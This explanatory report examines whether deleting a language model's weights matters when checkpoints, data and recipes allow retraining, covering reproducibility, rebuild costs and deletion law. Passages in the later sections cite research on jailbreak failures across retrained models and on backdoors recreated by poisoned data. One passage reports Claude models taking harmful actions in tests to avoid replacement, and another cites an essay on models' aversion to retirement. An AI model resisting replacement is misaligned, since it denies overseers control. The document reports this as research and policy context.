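# Whether deleting an AI model's weights matters when it can be retrained

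## What is left when a model's final weights are deleted?

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which run to billions in current systems. Together with the model's architecture, the weights determine how it behaves. They are stored as an ordinary computer file. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts the top openly downloadable models at around one terabyte, which fits on a single consumer drive. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model.

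Deleting a model's final weights has become a legal remedy. Regulators have ordered it for models built on unlawfully obtained data, and some legislators want it for systems they consider too dangerous to exist. But developing a model also leaves behind datasets, code, earlier saved versions, models derived from it and people who remember how they built it. *The Closing Window* describes verifiable deletion of weights as an unsolved problem, but this section assumes that every copy of the final weights is gone, including backups. How much of the model is then left, and how soon could it be restored?

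### How a model is made

Commercial developers publish little about their training pipelines. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 models, so they are a convenient example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training stages in order and lists what each one produced.

Building a model starts with text such as web pages, academic papers and computer code. The developer removes duplicates and low-quality material, then decides how much of each source to use for training. For Olmo 3, the cleaned pool came to 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the mixture drawn from it came to about 6 trillion. Someone with only the pool would have to work out the proportions again before training, a step they could skip if they had the mixture.

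A developer that deletes a model's weights but keeps its recipe can retrain the model without repeating the experiments that produced the recipe. The Olmo team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, then applied it to one of 32 billion. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that the team behind SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, ran more than 100 trial runs to test individual choices. Together with debugging, these took 161,280 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip working for an hour), compared with 276,480 for the main run. Experiments seem to take an even larger share of computing at companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final training runs made up 9.6% of such spending at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Those totals include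 research on other models, so they don't show how much a developer would save when rebuilding one particular model.

Next, in pre-training, the model works through the mixture and adjusts its weights at every step to predict the text a little better. This takes weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of chips. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that chip and machine failures caused 419 of the 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3. Developers therefore save a checkpoint at regular intervals, so that a crash loses hours of work instead of the whole run. Checkpoints accumulate because of this routine precaution, not because anyone is trying to defeat a deletion order.

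A full checkpoint contains both the weights and the optimizer state, the extra numbers that the training algorithm keeps for every weight. In the common set-up that Han and colleagues describe, each working weight takes 2 bytes and its optimizer state takes another 12. For a model of 70 billion weights, that means 140 gigabytes for the weights and 980 for the full checkpoint. The 12 bytes consist of two running averages, which steer the next update, and a more precise copy of the weight itself. A developer that deletes the weights file from its last checkpoint but keeps the optimizer file can recover the weights by rounding these copies, so deleting every copy of the weights has to include the ones in the optimizer file.

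Losing the running averages does less damage, because they build up again as training continues. *LLMTailor* (2026), a paper on a tool for making checkpoints smaller, warns that resuming training without them can still cause large spikes or noisy updates.

In *SwaFlow*, Oba, Mizuki and colleagues (2026) saved a full training state every 20 billion tokens, in runs that mostly lasted 2 trillion. If only the final weights of a run that long were deleted, at most the last 1% of its training would be lost. Training can resume from any of the 386 states they released, and their code regenerates the exact order of the documents from a single starting number.

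Pre-training often ends with shorter stages on selected material. Olmo 3 had one stage of 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics and code, and another of long documents. The resulting base model has most of the knowledge but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer turns it into a product by fine-tuning it on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader (a program or another model) scores the attempts. Each step leaves its own data and usually its own checkpoint. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) document two other fully open model families, and both come with checkpoints from the separate post-training stages, so an outsider can resume training from any of them. The base model is the most valuable of these intermediate products because pre-training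 took about 47 of the 56 days that the Olmo team needed for its 32-billion-weight model.

After release, traces of the model spread beyond the developer's storage. Users save conversations, customers fine-tune the model, and others compress it to run on smaller machines or train new models on its answers.

The last thing left is what the engineers remember from training the model. Published reports "only show what worked", as Hugging Face's team puts it, and leave out loss spikes and subtle bugs. The SmolLM3 team restarted its main run after a trillion tokens because of a problem that its small experiments had not revealed. Engineers who have dealt with a problem like that know where to look the next time, even if nobody wrote it down.

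### The inventory

| Artefact | What it contains | What it allows someone to do later |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The finished model | Run it at once (gone, by assumption) |
| Optimizer state | Running averages for each weight, usually with a precise copy of the weight | Continue a run from where it stopped; recover the weights of that moment from the copy |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Weights from earlier in training, often with optimizer state | Resume from that point, or use a late one as it stands |
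| Base model | Weights after pre-training | Skip pre-training and redo only post-training |
| Datasets | Cleaned pools, final mixtures, example answers, preference pairs | Repeat a training stage without collecting anything |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks and graders | Problems, and the means of scoring attempts | Teach the same skills again, to this model or another |
| Code and settings | Training programs, architecture, learning rates, order of steps | Rerun the recipe without searching for it |
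| Run logs | Loss curves, crashes, manual interventions | Check whether a new run is on course |
| Saved outputs | Conversations, test answers, generated training text | Train another model to imitate the deleted one; compare a rebuilt model with it |
| Derived models | Fine-tuned, merged, compressed or distilled versions | Use one as a substitute or as a starting point |
| Know-how | What staff learned, including what nobody wrote down | Fill gaps in the records and avoid old mistakes, possibly for a new employer |

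Few of these are useful alone. A dataset can't produce a model without code and chips, and a grader needs a model to grade. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of model architectures, comes with recipes and test results for 48 training runs whose weights the researchers could not release, "so reproducing these models requires retraining". People outside the project are in the same position as if the weights had been deleted. Even with a complete recipe, retraining may be unaffordable. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small model on a tight budget, points out that a pipeline can be fully reproducible and still cost too much for a small research group to rerun. Files that a large laboratory could use to retrain a model in a few weeks can therefore be unusable for a university department.

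### The same model, or one just as good

"Bringing the model back" can mean producing either an identical model or an equivalent one. An identical model has weights that match the deleted ones bit for bit. An equivalent model has about the same capabilities but different weights, and its behaviour may differ in detail.

Retraining normally produces a similar model with slightly different weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-1B* why even a perfect recipe doesn't give the same weights: computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ in its last digits from a + (b + c), and different hardware adds in different orders. Their own model is an exception, built so that others can reproduce each training step exactly.

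Which standard applies depends on who wants the model back and why. A court that needs to know how the deleted model answered a particular question on a particular day would want the identical model, as would a scientist checking a published measurement. A company selling a coding assistant doesn't need the identical model, and neither does a criminal who used it to write malware, so a deletion can make no difference to them even if it is irreversible by the strict standard.

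The looser standard also has a problem, because whether two models are "about the same" depends on what is measured. They can have the same average test scores but differ on the one skill that prompted the deletion, or in how readily they refuse to use it. Anyone who calls a rebuilt model equivalent should say which abilities or behaviors they mean.

### What a deletion is for

Sometimes the aim is only to stop a harmful use, as with the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), an announcement by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, states that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. That requirement does not involve deletion. Companies would also have to preserve forensic records after certain incidents, and a news report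 on the Office's website lists model weights among those records. A deletion order could therefore destroy a file that investigators may want. When the aim is only to stop a harmful use, retraining matters only if the rebuilt model returns to that use.

A second aim of deletion is to take away an unlawful gain. In January 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed an order against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had allegedly misled customers and then used their pictures to improve its face recognition software. Commissioner Chopra (2021) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* that under the order the company must "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Deleting only the photographs would have left the improvement in the software. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that value from protected inputs can persist in the weights, so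 a remedy may have to cover the model itself. Lawyers call such a remedy algorithmic disgorgement, and *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes it from the narrower duty to remove particular items from a training dataset.

If the wrong lies in the data, a developer that retrains without that data has complied. Everalbum's successor, Paravision, told Biometric Update, a trade publication, that the face recognition model it released in September 2020 used no data from the photo app's users. If the company's account is right, Paravision did not evade the order by returning to the market with a similar product, since the order was not meant to eliminate face recognition. Resuming from a checkpoint already trained on the photographs would have been different, because the company would have regained the benefit of using them.

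The third aim is to remove a dangerous capability, and here the conclusion about retraining is the opposite. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from September 2026 that has not become law, propose a federal agency that would supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". They define superintelligence by what a system can do, regardless of where its data came from, so a developer that destroyed such a system and rebuilt it from properly licensed text would have recreated the whole danger. *The Closing Window* makes the same point: "Simply deleting the model would not resolve the problem." Sanders and Casar seem to see the difficulty, since their bill would also forbid anyone to develop such a system again.

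The same division appears in research on unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) sorts the applications of unlearning into those that concern the influence of data and those that concern what a model can do. If a legal order does not specify which of these it covers, the developer, and later the judge, must guess whether a retrained model breaches it.

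### The quickest surviving route

All this reduces to one rule: a deletion delays a return only for as long as the quickest surviving route takes. If the surviving artefacts offer several routes back, taking times t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, the delay is the smallest of them:

D = min(t₁, t₂, t₃, …)

The estimated time for each route to retraining the model has to include finding the chips and the staff. These estimates assume the developer wants its model back, and one that has lost interest may never rebuild it. Which routes count also depends on how closely the new model must match the old one and on why the weights were deleted. Someone who insists on an identical model must exclude every route that leads only to an equivalent one. If the objection is to the training data, routes that avoid that data are also excluded, because they bring back nothing objectionable.

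A hypothetical developer, Tarn, deletes the final weights of its assistant but keeps everything else, including the last checkpoint from reinforcement learning, saved ten steps before the end. Tarn could load that checkpoint and be serving customers the same afternoon, and few of them would notice the difference. Redoing post-training from the base model would take, say, two weeks, and starting again from the data would take three months.

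If a regulator also ordered Tarn to destroy its datasets, the delay would still be an afternoon, because the quickest way to restore the assistant doesn't use them. An order to destroy the post-training checkpoints would raise the delay to two weeks, provided that Tarn had no compressed version of the assistant running on customers' laptops. The three months would matter only if the base model and the earlier checkpoints were destroyed too.

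Suppose the regulator acted because Tarn had put stolen medical records into its pre-training data. The afternoon route and the two-week route both bring back a model that learned from those records, so Tarn may take neither. The regulator should want Tarn to take the three-month route, with the records left out. If the regulator acted instead because the assistant could break into the control systems of power stations, even a clean three-month retraining would defeat the order, because it would restore that ability.

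## Does retraining bring back the same model?

Retraining from the same recipe usually produces a model that gets about the same test scores as the deleted one but answers many individual questions differently. It almost never produces an identical model. Some researchers have rebuilt models bit for bit, but only because they prepared for it before training began.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

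Training involves adding up very long lists of numbers, and because computers round after each addition, the total can depend on the order. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

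Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example that adds 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in a 32-bit format and rounds the total to a 16-bit one. Adding the numbers in that order gives 23.390625, while adding 0.2 before the long number gives 23.375. The exact total is almost halfway between these two neighbouring 16-bit values, so a tiny error in the 32-bit sum determines which way the computer rounds.

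A difference this small is harmless in a single sum, but every training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. The difference therefore enters all later calculations, and after many thousands of steps the two runs can have quite different weights.

The order of additions depends on the hardware. GPUs, the chips that most models train on, split a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and GPUs with different numbers of computing units split it differently. Delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order in which partial results arrive. Srivastava and colleagues got different weights when they trained on three types of NVIDIA GPU, even though they used the same software version and random seed and switched on the software's repeatability settings.

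Donaghy and colleagues explain that those settings make a program repeatable only on one machine. The settings are therefore little help to a developer that has replaced its chips since the original run. Chips also differ in how they round. When they multiply two numbers and add a third, some round only at the end, while others also round after the multiplication. NVIDIA GPUs preserve numbers extremely close to zero by default, but Apple's change them to exactly zero.

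Training also deliberately uses randomness. Before the first step, a program fills the weights with random numbers and shuffles the documents so that all the code or all the poetry doesn't come at once. It computes these random choices from a single starting number, the seed. The same seed can produce different choices on different hardware. Donaghy and colleagues note that ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs each turn it into different random numbers. Even on one kind of GPU, the numbers can depend on how the program divides the work. The document order usually changes with the number of chips, too, because each chip draws its share of the data separately.

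### Replaying a run exactly

An engineer can deal with all of these causes by recording every random choice and fixing the order of every sum. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, did this for training on a single GPU. The system keeps a full checkpoint, the training examples and a log with one 32-byte record for each small batch. Each record holds the random seed, the learning rate (which sets how far an update moves the weights), the update number and some checks against file errors. A separate list gives the examples in each batch, in order. To replay the run, a program loads the checkpoint and processes the same batches with the recorded settings, on the same type of chip and with the same software.

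The largest test used Pythia 2.8B, an open research model. The replay exactly matched all 2,775,208,960 of the original's parameters and its optimizer state. Replays of a smaller Pythia model and of Meta's Llama 3.2 1B were also exact. For Pythia 2.8B, the log and the list took up 4.1 megabytes in total, while one checkpoint took up 11.1 gigabytes. Someone searching a company's storage for traces of a deleted model could easily overlook files that small, but anyone who has them, along with an earlier checkpoint and the data, can rebuild the identical model.

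Replaying saves no time. The original Pythia run took 3,183 seconds and the replay took 3,192, about 53 minutes each. The run was short, making 1,266 updates to a model that others had already trained. Abdullah X did not test training on several GPUs, which would also have to combine their results in a fixed order to reproduce the same model. This is a serious gap because large pre-training runs always use many GPUs.

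Exact replay also works for fine-tuning somewhat larger models. In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) sought a way for customers to check whether a company hired to fine-tune a model had actually done so. They reproduced 2,100 training steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, although their method froze the original weights and trained only a small set of additional ones. They stress that a replay needs not only the earlier weights but also the optimizer state, the state of the random-number generator, and the exact position in the data and in the learning-rate schedule. A developer that kept only the earlier weights can still continue training from them, but should expect an equivalent model rather than an identical one.

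### Replaying a run without some of the data

Abdullah X built the system to remove the influence of particular examples, so the results also matter for orders about unlawful data. Such an order seems to call for the model that the developer would have had without that data, but there are several ways to leave an example out. The developer can keep its place in the batch and give it no weight, let the batch shrink, or fill the gap with the next example. On the smallest Pythia model, these three methods produced three different sets of weights from the same remaining data. A regulator who asks for "the model without the data" therefore has to specify a procedure or accept any equivalent model.

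The same experiments show how little checkpoints help when the unwanted data is spread throughout the training set. A clean rebuild has to start before the first unwanted example. If a run goes through T examples in random order and m of them are unwanted, the first of these appears on average at position (T + 1)/(m + 1). The developer then has to redo this share of the run:

share to redo ≈ m/(m + 1)

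On average, the developer would have to repeat half the run to remove one unwanted example, and 95% of it to remove 20. A developer that mixed thousands of stolen records into its training data would have to start again almost from the beginning, no matter how many checkpoints it had saved. But if all the unwanted data came late in training, the developer could avoid most of the work by restarting from a checkpoint saved just before it.

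### A whole pre-training run that others can repeat

Replaying a training run on different hardware is harder. Srivastava and colleagues had the first machine calculate with more digits than it needed and then round. When a result fell close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the machine recorded which way it rounded, and the second machine copied that choice. This gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU, but only for two small models, the larger of which was GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

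For Open-1B, released in September 2026, Donaghy and colleagues made a complete pre-training run exactly reproducible. Their software adds the numbers in every sum in one fixed order on all hardware. It also rounds numbers very close to zero to exactly zero everywhere, because Apple's chips do so anyway. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the thousandth random number is the same on every machine. The training text forms a single stream whose order depends only on the seed and the list of data files. Adding GPUs changes which GPU loads a passage but not when the model trains on it. The GPUs also combine their results in a fixed order.

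The team trained the model, which has 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens using 48 GPUs for about 28 days. They saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and published a hash for every step, a short code computed from the model's state that changes if any bit of that state does. Anyone can check a step by repeating the work of all 48 GPUs, one after another, on an ordinary computer and comparing the hashes. Repeating all 80,957 steps would take far too long, so the team hopes that many volunteers will each check a few. The run stopped and restarted several times, and as an early test the team compared the hashes of the steps that ran twice.

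If someone deleted only Open-1B's final weights, its developers could recover identical weights by repeating at most 100 steps from the last checkpoint. At the pace of the last part of the run, this would take less than 80 minutes on the original machines. If the checkpoints were gone as well, the developers could still reproduce the same weights from the data, code and seed with about four more weeks of training. Deleting the weights would therefore be reversible even if only an identical model counts as the same model.

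This guarantee makes training much slower. On the same 48 GPUs, ordinary software processed 5.2 times as many tokens per second as the Open-1B software, and about 6.7 times as many when the Open-1B software also calculated its fingerprints. To limit the slowdown, the team did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which made the model's predictions slightly worse. The team also had only enough computing power to train on a tenth of the text that the Allen Institute had used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B averaged 25.4 across a set of tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

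Commercial developers have little reason to accept such a slowdown. Ordinary training runs don't record the seed for each batch or the order of each addition, and developers can't add these records afterwards. Even fully open projects such as Olmo don't allow an exact rebuild, according to Donaghy and colleagues. For nearly every existing model, then, nobody can recreate the exact weights once every copy is gone, including the higher-precision copy in the optimizer file.

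### How alike are two runs of the same recipe?

Most people who want a deleted model back would accept an equivalent one, so it matters how much two runs of the same recipe differ. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared 50 pre-training runs, ten at each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. All the runs used the same code, settings and 300 billion tokens of English text. Only the seeds differed, which changed the starting weights and how the documents were distributed among batches.

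Runs of the same size nearly always had similar average accuracy on multiple-choice tests, but they often chose different answers to the same question. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models always give the same answer and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance. It settled at about 0.5, which would mean that two models give the same answer about 62% of the time on questions with four equally popular options. A court could learn very little from such a replacement about how a deleted model had answered a particular question.

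Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers. Their prediction error jumped during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. None of the 40 smaller runs did this. A developer that retrains from a proven recipe should therefore still watch the run closely, and may have to go back to a checkpoint and try again.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five of the ten runs at each size to compare the probabilities that the models assign to the next word. If one run gives a word s the probability p(s) and another gives it q(s), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is:

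KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

The sum covers all possible next words, and it is zero if the two runs make identical predictions. If one run gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is about 0.51.

The runs began almost alike, because an untrained model gives every word nearly the same probability. They became more alike between steps 16 and 256, while learning how common each word is. They then diverged rapidly until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though they all kept getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as different as they had started.

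By the end of training, the runs agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" and "of". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and their predictions for rare words differed more than they had before training. A retrained model is therefore most likely to differ from the original in its choice of rare words, which presumably include many names and technical terms.

If the trend continues at larger sizes, two training runs of a commercial model would produce more similar models than these small runs did. But the largest models in these runs have only 410 million weights, and repeating larger runs is expensive.

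### Do safety failures come back?

Two models can have the same average scores and still fail on different dangerous requests. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested this on 150 models of about a billion weights. They started with three pre-training runs of each of 25 data recipes. They then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, changing only the order of the training examples. They gave every model the same 3,212 harmful requests, worded to get around safety training, and collected 20 answers to each.

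The researchers calculated the correlation between each pair of models' patterns of failure, correcting for the randomness of the answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models were weak and strong on exactly the same requests.

| What the two models share | Correlation between their failures |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| Recipe and seed, but separate pre-training runs (one recipe only) | 0.844 |
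| Recipe, but different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither recipe nor pre-training run | 0.779 |

Chang and colleagues repeated one pre-training run twice from the same seed, with identical starting weights and the same data in the same order. This result is the most relevant to a deleted model, because a developer with good records of an ordinary run could do the same. The new models were only slightly closer to the original than models from a different seed, which had a correlation of 0.814 for that recipe. Different hardware doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the two repeats ran on the same type of GPU and still had a correlation of only 0.851 with each other. Keeping the seed therefore does little to preserve a model's particular weaknesses if the arithmetic isn't exactly reproducible.

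How often a model failed depended much more on the recipe. The researchers attribute 49% of the variation in failure rates to the recipe, 32% to the pre-training run and 19% to the order of examples in safety training. These shares are rough, with a range of 12% to 70% for the recipe. The program that judged the answers also missed many refusals, but when two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers by hand, models that shared a base model still matched each other better than models that shared only a recipe.

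Most of the model's weaknesses thus come from the base model. A developer that deletes its finished assistant but keeps the base model can repeat the safety training and get nearly the same weaknesses back. If the developer deletes the base model too, retraining produces a noticeably different set.

An inspector could use this to check a company's claim that it had retrained a model from scratch. Given a model and 75 candidates, Chang and colleagues could always identify the candidate built on the same base model from the failures alone. With only 50 requests, they were right 98% of the time. The inspector would need test results from the deleted model, and the method might fail if the company had changed its post-training, since the researchers tested only one post-training recipe.

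Resuming from a late checkpoint should produce a model closer to the original than starting again would, but even a short final part of pre-training can change how the model behaves. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which copies of one model were trained on different text for the last 1% of pre-training and then refused different requests, despite identical post-training. A developer resuming from a checkpoint would normally reuse the original text, so the new model would probably differ less from the original than those copies differed from each other.

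Random variation in fine-tuning can also change how often a model fulfills unsafe requests. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing models on harmless examples, which weakened their safety training. They repeated each run with five random seeds and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. The models' answers were also partly random, so the seeds may not account for the whole difference.

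### Which flaws return

A flaw that comes from the training recipe is likely to return when the developer retrains the model. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few planted examples in the training data can be enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone else can trigger. A developer that deleted such a model and retrained it on the same data would probably recreate the backdoor. To get rid of it, the developer would have to find and remove the planted examples.

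A flaw that depends on chance may disappear when a model is retrained, but others can take its place. Chang and colleagues found requests that got past one model at least nine times out of ten. Only 61% of those requests got past a second model, trained with the same recipe, as reliably. The second model had reliable weaknesses of its own, so retraining with the same recipe should not make a model safer on average.

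A developer usually can't tell from a single model whether retraining would bring back a flaw. Seeing the flaw once shows that training can produce it, but not how often. Researchers can estimate the frequency by training a small model many times, but this is rarely affordable for a large one. Safety tests of the old model therefore can't replace tests of the rebuilt one.

The ability of Tarn's assistant to break into power stations probably depends on the training data, the reinforcement-learning tasks and the size of the model, so retraining would likely restore that ability. If the regulator had instead acted because the assistant gave dangerous advice in reply to one oddly worded question, the rebuilt assistant might answer that question safely and fail on a different one.

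The prediction about power stations goes beyond the direct evidence, because none of these studies measured a dangerous ability and their models were far too small to have one like this. The studies do show that average performance on ordinary tasks usually returns after retraining. A regulator would be unwise to rely on a dangerous skill being the exception.

### When someone wants that particular model

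Retraining restores a model's abilities more reliably than it restores the particular model. Deleting the weights can therefore be a permanent loss for someone who values that model, even if the developer keeps its data, code and staff. A new model trained on the old one's saved answers might still pick up some of its traits.

AI companies regularly withdraw old models from use, and some users object. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Fiora Starlight (2026) writes on behalf of Anima Labs, a research group that objects "quite strongly" to how companies do this. Starlight argues that many models, especially older versions of Anthropic's Claude, are averse to their retirement. People dispute whether that aversion matters morally, but the essay shows that some people care about a particular model and wouldn't be satisfied with a more capable successor.

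In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of future models that its own staff use heavily, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives several reasons. Some users find a specific model especially useful or compelling even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers want to compare old models with new ones. In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement, and the company hopes that gentler retirement will reduce this risk. Most speculatively, models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, welcomed the promise as going beyond anything at other AI labs.

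A company can preserve a model's weights without keeping the model available to users. Storing weights costs little, but the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for software developers, listed six recently retired models, and requests to them fail. On the same page, Anthropic repeats its promise to preserve weights and says it hopes to make past models public again at some point.

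Anthropic has already made one exception. It retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept the model available to paying users of its chat service and, on request, to software developers, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company chose Opus 3 partly because many users were fond of its character, and it did not promise to do the same for other models.

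A developer that wants to be able to bring back a particular model can save its weights, which is much simpler than making the whole training run reproducible. This takes one file and doesn't slow down training. But a court could order the file destroyed even if the company had promised to keep it, and Anthropic's commitment does not mention legal orders. If a court ordered Anthropic to destroy the weights of an old Claude model, people attached to that model would lose it for good, while customers who needed only its abilities would probably have moved to a better one already.

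## How long would the developer need to rebuild the model?

A developer that deletes only its final weights could have an equivalent model running again in anywhere from hours to a few months. The time depends mostly on which checkpoint survived, and also on how many chips the developer can spare and how long post-training takes. Rebuilding an identical model would also require replaying the training exactly, which hardly any developer has prepared to do.

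### Estimating the time

The computing time for a rebuild is:

time = remaining computation ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Remaining computation is the number of arithmetic operations needed to get from the last surviving checkpoint to the finished model. Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could perform each second if it never had to wait. Chips often wait for data from memory or for results from other chips, and utilisation is the share of peak speed they actually reach. Ettinger and colleagues report about 41% for pre-training their 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model.

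Pre-training takes about six operations per token for every weight used to process that token, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a technical report by the chip maker NVIDIA. Many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of the weights for each token, so only those weights count toward the total.

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 and reported how much computing each stage of its training had taken, which few companies do. The model has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion work on each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a variant of NVIDIA's H100 chip with slower connections. Each H800 can perform up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second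 in 16-bit arithmetic. At a utilisation of 35%, the formula gives:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2,048 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) ≈ 4.7 million seconds ≈ 54 days

The 35% was calculated from DeepSeek's reported chip time, so it can't confirm the company's figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) provides a better check by applying general scaling formulas to the model's published design. It predicts about 2.5 million GPU-hours for the training, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people have doubted the company's numbers, but a prediction this close makes a large understatement unlikely.

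A developer with records of its own run doesn't need to count operations, because it knows how many GPU-hours each stage took. DeepSeek reported 2,664,000 for pre-training, 119,000 for a stage that taught the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training. The company assumed a price of $2 per GPU-hour. On the same 2,048 chips, a rebuild would have taken:

| What survived | GPU-hours left | Time | Cost |
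|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code, but no checkpoints | 2,788,000 | 57 days | $5.6 million |
| A checkpoint from 90% of the way through pre-training | 390,400 | 8 days | $781,000 |
| The finished base model | 5,000 | 2.4 hours | $10,000 |

If DeepSeek had deleted only the final weights, it could have made an equivalent model in an afternoon. If it had also deleted the base model and every checkpoint, it would have needed almost two months and more than 500 times as much money.

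Large runs also lose time to breakdowns. Ettinger and colleagues report that their 32-billion-weight model trained at 1,960 tokens per second on each chip. At that speed, the main stage of pre-training should have taken about 32,500 chip-days, but it took about 40,700. Crashes, restarts and other engineering problems seem to have added a quarter to the expected time, and a rebuild would have breakdowns too.

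### Post-training now takes much longer

The 2.4 hours for post-training were typical of an earlier period. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that spending on reinforcement learning was still "small for all players", according to the newsletter Signal to Noise. Developers have since moved from ever larger pre-training runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning on an existing base model. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calls this change a "massive shift".

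The time needed to rebuild a model depends partly on how much computing its post-training takes. DeepSeek's post-training took 0.2% as much computing as pre-training for V3 and, according to the company, more than 10% for V3.2 about a year later. If V3's post-training had taken 10%, redoing it from the finished base model would have required 5.4 days and about $530,000. Starting from the 90% checkpoint would have taken 13 days instead of 8. Starting from scratch would also have taken five days longer, a much smaller relative increase.

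For some products, training after the base model takes a much larger share of the computing. The software company Cursor made its coding model Composer 2.5 by continuing to train Kimi K2.5, an openly downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot (*Introducing Composer 2.5*). Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's training accounted for 85% of the total computing, which includes some further pre-training as well as reinforcement learning. The rest presumably went into Moonshot's original model. If DeepSeek-V3 had been made in these proportions, everything after the base model would have taken about 320 days on its 2,048 chips, and keeping the base model would have saved only 15% of the computing. For a model like Composer, keeping the checkpoints from the later stages therefore saves more than keeping the base model, which anyone can download.

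OpenAI seems to have built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports this, and also that post-training alone drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months. How much computing the post-training took is uncertain. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's early reasoning models, such as o1, took between 1% and 30% of the computing used to train their base models.

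Reinforcement learning's share of training compute will probably keep growing. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits curves to training results and uses them to find the best way to split a computing budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. With a small budget, extra pre-training helps more, but reinforcement learning should get a larger share as the budget grows. The curves may not hold for models much larger than those used to fit them.

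Reinforcement learning also takes more days than its share of the computing suggests. The model spends much of the time writing attempts at tasks, and chips do this less efficiently than they process existing text. In their estimates of training costs, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they assume 5% to 20% in the main text of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix. The same number of operations can therefore take several times as many GPU-hours in reinforcement learning as in pre-training.

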